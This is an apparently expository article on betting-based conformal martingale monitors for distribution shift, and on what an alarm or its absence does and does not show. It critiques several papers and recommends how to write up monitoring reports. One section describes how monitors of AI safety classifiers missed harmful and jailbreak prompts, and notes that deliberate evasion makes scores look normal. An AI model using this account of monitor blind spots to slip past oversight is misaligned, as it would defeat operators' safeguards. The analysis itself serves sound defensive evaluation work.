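The absence of an alarm can also depend on when monitoring stops. In the MAPIE example, two betting schemes needed about 190 and 410 examples to detect the same shift. If the stream had ended 300 examples after the shift, an operator using the slower scheme would have reported no alarm, even though the faster scheme would already have detected the shift from the same data and scores.

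A very low capital is not evidence that nothing has changed. On an unchanged stream in the same example, the faster scheme ended with a capital of 0.000132. Unless the operator restarts the betting, the gambler must win back these losses before an alarm can sound.

Evidence can also fade as new examples enter the comparison sample. After the move to (2, 2) in the Gaussian example, the average p-value rises from about 0.33 to 0.42 when half the sample is new and 0.48 when 90% is new, so the gambler's advantage almost disappears. A shift that the monitor misses early may therefore never cause an alarm.

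Shaer and colleagues prevent this by comparing every new score with a fixed reference sample. Let p be the share of reference scores that are at most as high as the new one. Apart from a scaling factor and a small smoothing term, the capital is multiplied at each step by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where η is the size and direction of the bet, chosen from earlier results, and ε allows for error in the estimated reference distribution. With 1,000 reference scores and 90% confidence in the estimate, ε is about 0.039. If the average p differs from 0.5 by more than this allowance, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability 1.

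A hidden shift doesn't meet this condition. The new scores have the same distribution as those in the reference population, so no bet has a positive expected gain when the allowance covers the estimation error. The test can also miss a visible shift that leaves the average rank near 0.5, such as one that moves all scores towards the middle.

A small reference sample makes shifts harder to detect even when they change the scores. Shaer and colleagues monitored an image classifier's uncertainty as it received corrupted photographs. With 500 or more reference images, their method detected the shift faster than a standard conformal martingale. With only 100 reference images and corruptions that changed the scores slightly, their method raised no alarm in 9 of 150 runs of 37,500 images, compared with 4 runs for the standard martingale.

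### No alarm, so no shift

To support the claim that no shift occurred, a monitor would need a score whose distribution changes under every possible shift, and enough data to detect each change. No practical monitor meets both conditions, but descriptions of current methods can give the impression that these methods do.

Prinster and colleagues write in their abstract that weighted conformal martingales lay a theoretical foundation for monitoring "any unexpected changepoints in the data distribution". They prove a limit on false alarms but leave the analysis of detection power to future work. In their regression experiments, the main martingale uses the absolute residual and a second one uses only the inputs. If every prediction error keeps its size but becomes positive, neither score's distribution changes, so the system cannot detect the shift.

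Shaer and colleagues likewise describe their test as one for "arbitrary distribution shifts". They justify using only scores by pointing out that any change in the scores implies a change in the data. An alarm is therefore evidence that the data changed. Treating the absence of an alarm as evidence that the data did not change would require the converse, that any change in the data changes the scores, which is false whenever different examples share a score.

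The MAPIE documentation presents its test as a way to tell whether new observations are "still exchangeable with the data used during model development". Although an alarm is evidence against exchangeability, the lack of one doesn't show that the data are exchangeable. The results table describes this outcome more accurately as "No rejection". The documentation's example uses the package's default score without naming it, and it tests only shifts that add a constant to the inputs.

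WATCH, a monitoring system by Prinster and colleagues, attributes an alarm from its main martingale to a concept shift if its input martingale raises no alarm. The input martingale scores each example by its distance to the nearest training input. Suppose the training data come equally from two clinics whose patients form separate clusters of the same shape and density. If patients from one clinic stop arriving, these distances keep their distribution. If the model's errors are larger at the remaining clinic, the main martingale can still raise an alarm, and WATCH would then report a concept shift although only the inputs had changed.

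Visible shifts can also go undetected. In tests on small photographs, a standard conformal martingale raised no alarm for several types of corruption at the highest severity. WATCH reacted faster, but it also missed some shifts at every level of severity.

A more defensible claim would name the shifts the monitor should have detected. If the monitor detected a certain shift within 200 examples in 95% of trials, 1,000 examples without an alarm are good evidence that this shift did not occur near the start of the period. They are little evidence against a shift that began 50 examples ago or a different kind of shift.

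### No alarm, so coverage held

If the monitor's score determines the predictor's score, shifts that leave the distribution of the monitor's score unchanged also preserve marginal coverage, so they do not invalidate this claim. The remaining risk is a shift that changes this distribution but that the monitor has not yet detected.

Suppose coverage falls from 90% to 80%. A gambler who bets only on whether the prediction set misses the true label can gain at most about 0.044 nats per prediction on average, and so needs about 105 predictions to raise the capital from 1 to 100. If coverage fell 50 predictions ago, there will usually be no alarm yet.

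When labels are available, an operator can measure coverage directly instead of inferring it from the lack of an alarm. If 900 of 1,000 independent prediction sets contained the true label, a 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 88% to 92%. This interval shows how far coverage could plausibly have fallen, which an alarm threshold does not. It applies to a single look at the end of the period, and continuous monitoring requires a wider one.

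The claim should also specify marginal coverage. Prinster and colleagues treat a covariate shift as benign if the weighted p-values stay uniform, which implies exact coverage at every level. By this standard, a shift can count as benign even if it moves all the missed diagnoses to one group of patients. A shift can also count as harmful when the prediction sets cover too many labels, because the sets are wider than necessary.

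### No alarm, so accuracy held

A report can make a claim about accuracy only if the score shows whether each prediction was right and the monitor has enough evidence. A monitor that never receives labels generally cannot meet the first requirement.

Leong's monitors used only the probability that a classifier assigned to "unsafe". In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 that were mostly harmful. The monitors raised an alarm on all 800 streams, but on 68 of them the alarm came before the shift. Leong excluded those 68 and the streams whose unchanged control had raised an alarm, which left 694, or 86.8%. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

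These alarms do not show that the classifiers had become less accurate. A classifier that correctly recognises harmful prompts gives them high scores, so its score distribution changes because it is working well. Leong describes the result as detection of "a constructed change in score distribution, not of accuracy degradation".

In a smaller experiment, by contrast, a classifier failed and its monitor usually raised no alarm. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts that one classifier had wrongly judged safe. Eighteen had an average score of about 0.01, much like harmless prompts. The software cut off the endings of the other four, which scored at least 0.75. The monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. Deliberate evasion tends to make a classifier's scores look normal, so a monitor that relies on those scores is a weak safeguard against it.

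Llama Guard 3 gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless ones. The shift was clearly visible in its scores, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs because there was usually too little evidence. Leong describes the collection as being at the margin of detectability. The first classifier missed the shift for a different reason, which is that its scores for most prompts did not show it.

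A monitor of the whole example may detect shifts that leave the score's distribution unchanged. Leong also ran a kernel test on the classifiers' internal representations of the prompts, and it detected all 120 shifted streams in a subset of the main experiment. But this test also measures change rather than accuracy, since the representations can change while every prediction remains correct.

### An alarm, so something changed

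Ville's inequality directly supports this claim, provided the p-values are valid and the data are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Even then, more than 1% of alarms can be false when each monitor has a 1% false-alarm probability. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 models, and 10 of them undergo a shift that their monitors detect. The other 990 monitors may raise about 10 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be false.

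Correct weights don't guarantee that weighted p-values are independent, although earlier versions of the WATCH paper stated that they do for any data distribution. The corrected version gives a counterexample with three observations. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but whenever the second is below 0.5, a gambler can expect to gain 8.3% by betting on the third. The corrected theorem requires that, given the values of the earlier observations, the next one does not depend on their order. WATCH's null hypothesis of covariate shift meets this condition.

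WATCH also makes an approximation once it starts to adapt to a covariate shift. It compares all later scores with the same fixed sample, which can make the p-values dependent, so its false-alarm guarantee then requires assuming that the sample represents the old score distribution exactly. Shaer and colleagues avoid this assumption with their allowance ε, but their guarantee holds only for most reference samples. In their simulations of detection power, the false-alarm probability is at most 5% for at least 90% of reference samples, so the overall probability could be as high as 14.5%.

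A valid alarm does not show what has changed. In one of Leong's shifts, harmful passages were supposed to appear inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so two thirds of the examples contained only harmless text. The monitors still raised alarms, which Leong attributes to the surrounding text rather than the harmful passages.

Ordinary variety in harmless data can also cause alarms. When Leong replaced the harmless test prompts with a mixture that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, one monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The data had changed in a sense, since the mixture differed from the original reference data, but detecting that difference did not help an operator looking for harmful prompts.

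### Testing for a higher loss

An operator who mainly cares about accuracy or another performance measure can test it directly. The loss-tracking test of Podkopaev and Ramdas does this by comparing confidence bounds on the loss before deployment with bounds on the loss since. Its limit on false alarms holds under continuous monitoring and for any kind of shift, and the labels can arrive late or in batches.

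The test can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In an experiment with distorted images of handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas tested for an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it seemed the mildest to a human eye.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead bet against a fixed limit on the loss. If z is the loss on the newest example, between 0 and 1, and r is the highest acceptable average, the capital is multiplied by

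1 + λ(z − r),

where λ is a nonnegative bet chosen before the label arrives. For a limit of 10% on the error rate and λ = 10/9, an error doubles the capital and a correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 1. If it is higher, the capital tends to grow once λ is suitably chosen. The guarantee on false alarms holds under any shift that keeps the expected loss at or below the limit at every step.

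These tests can still miss a rise in loss. With 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment, Podkopaev and Ramdas's upper bound on the error rate is about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. If the tolerance is 5 points, the test can be expected to give a warning only when the error rate since deployment is more than about 7.5 points above the old one. A lasting rise of 6 points exceeds the tolerance but may never trigger a warning.

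A late rise in the error rate can also be hard to see in the average. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 predictions and 20% afterwards, the average since deployment reaches 17.5% only after another 30,000 predictions. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step to remedy this, although doing so gives the weaker guarantee of a long average time between false alarms.

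Conformal martingales can be faster than a test for loss of coverage when a shift changes the distribution of the scores. Prinster and colleagues changed the labels in three data sets in ways that depended on the inputs. The conformal martingales raised an alarm after 115 to 192 examples on average, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 475 to 813 to detect the loss of coverage. That test used only whether each label fell inside its prediction set, and it had to allow for error in a separate sample.

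A loss test also cannot detect a change that leaves the loss it measures the same. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients, half of them missed diseases and half false alarms. If all 100 errors become missed diseases, the error rate is still 10%. To detect the change, the operator would have to give missed diseases a higher loss or monitor them separately.

An operator with labels can obtain positive evidence that performance is acceptable. For independent examples from one distribution, Timans and colleagues describe a reversed test that bets on the loss being below the limit. Each example multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(r − z), where r is the limit and z is the loss. If the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, the best λ is 5/9. An error then halves the capital, a correct prediction raises it by 5.6%, and the capital grows from 1 to 100 in about 275 labelled examples.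 The operator can then report that the error rate is below 10%, and the procedure has at most a 1% chance of supporting this claim if it is false. The method assumes a constant error rate, so it doesn't rule out a recent deterioration.

### What to state in the report

A report should first name the score and state whether it uses labels and whether the operator refitted it during monitoring. Without this information, readers cannot work out which shifts the monitor would miss. If there were several monitors, the report should list all their scores and explain how they share the permitted false-alarm probability.

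The report should also state where the reference data came from, how many examples they contain, and whether the comparison sample included new examples. These details affect how far readers can trust the stated false-alarm rate. For example, Leong's false-alarm rates of at most 1% for the conformal martingale come from streams redrawn from the same 500 scores that served as the reference, not from new prompts.

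The operator should test the monitor on plausible shifts before deployment and report how often and how quickly it detected each one. Delays can vary widely even for one method. In Leong's main experiment, the average delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for real jailbreak prompts with one classifier to 93.9 for prompts rewritten in Singlish with another. The report should count runs that ended without an alarm, because averaging only the successful runs makes the monitor look faster than it is. The number of trials also matters, because even if the monitor detects the shift in all 50 trials, the true probability of a miss could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

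A report should measure detection delays from the start of the shift. The MAPIE table gives positions in the whole stream, so readers must subtract the 1,080 examples before the change. For a second, stronger shift, the subtraction gives delays of 66 examples for the jumper scheme and 173 for the plug-in scheme, although the accompanying text says the plug-in scheme typically reacts faster.

Finally, the report should list important properties that the monitor does not check, such as accuracy when the score does not use labels, or coverage within particular groups. For the delivery firm with city and countryside routes, a sound statement might be: "We compared the absolute errors of 1,000 new deliveries with those of 10,000 earlier ones, using a fixed model, and the capital never reached the alarm threshold of 100. If the typical error had risen from 1 to 3 minutes in the city and fallen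 from 3 to 1.2 minutes in the countryside, even a very good monitor of these errors would have needed about 1,700 deliveries to detect the change. We did not monitor whether deliveries were early or late, or how errors were divided between the two regions."
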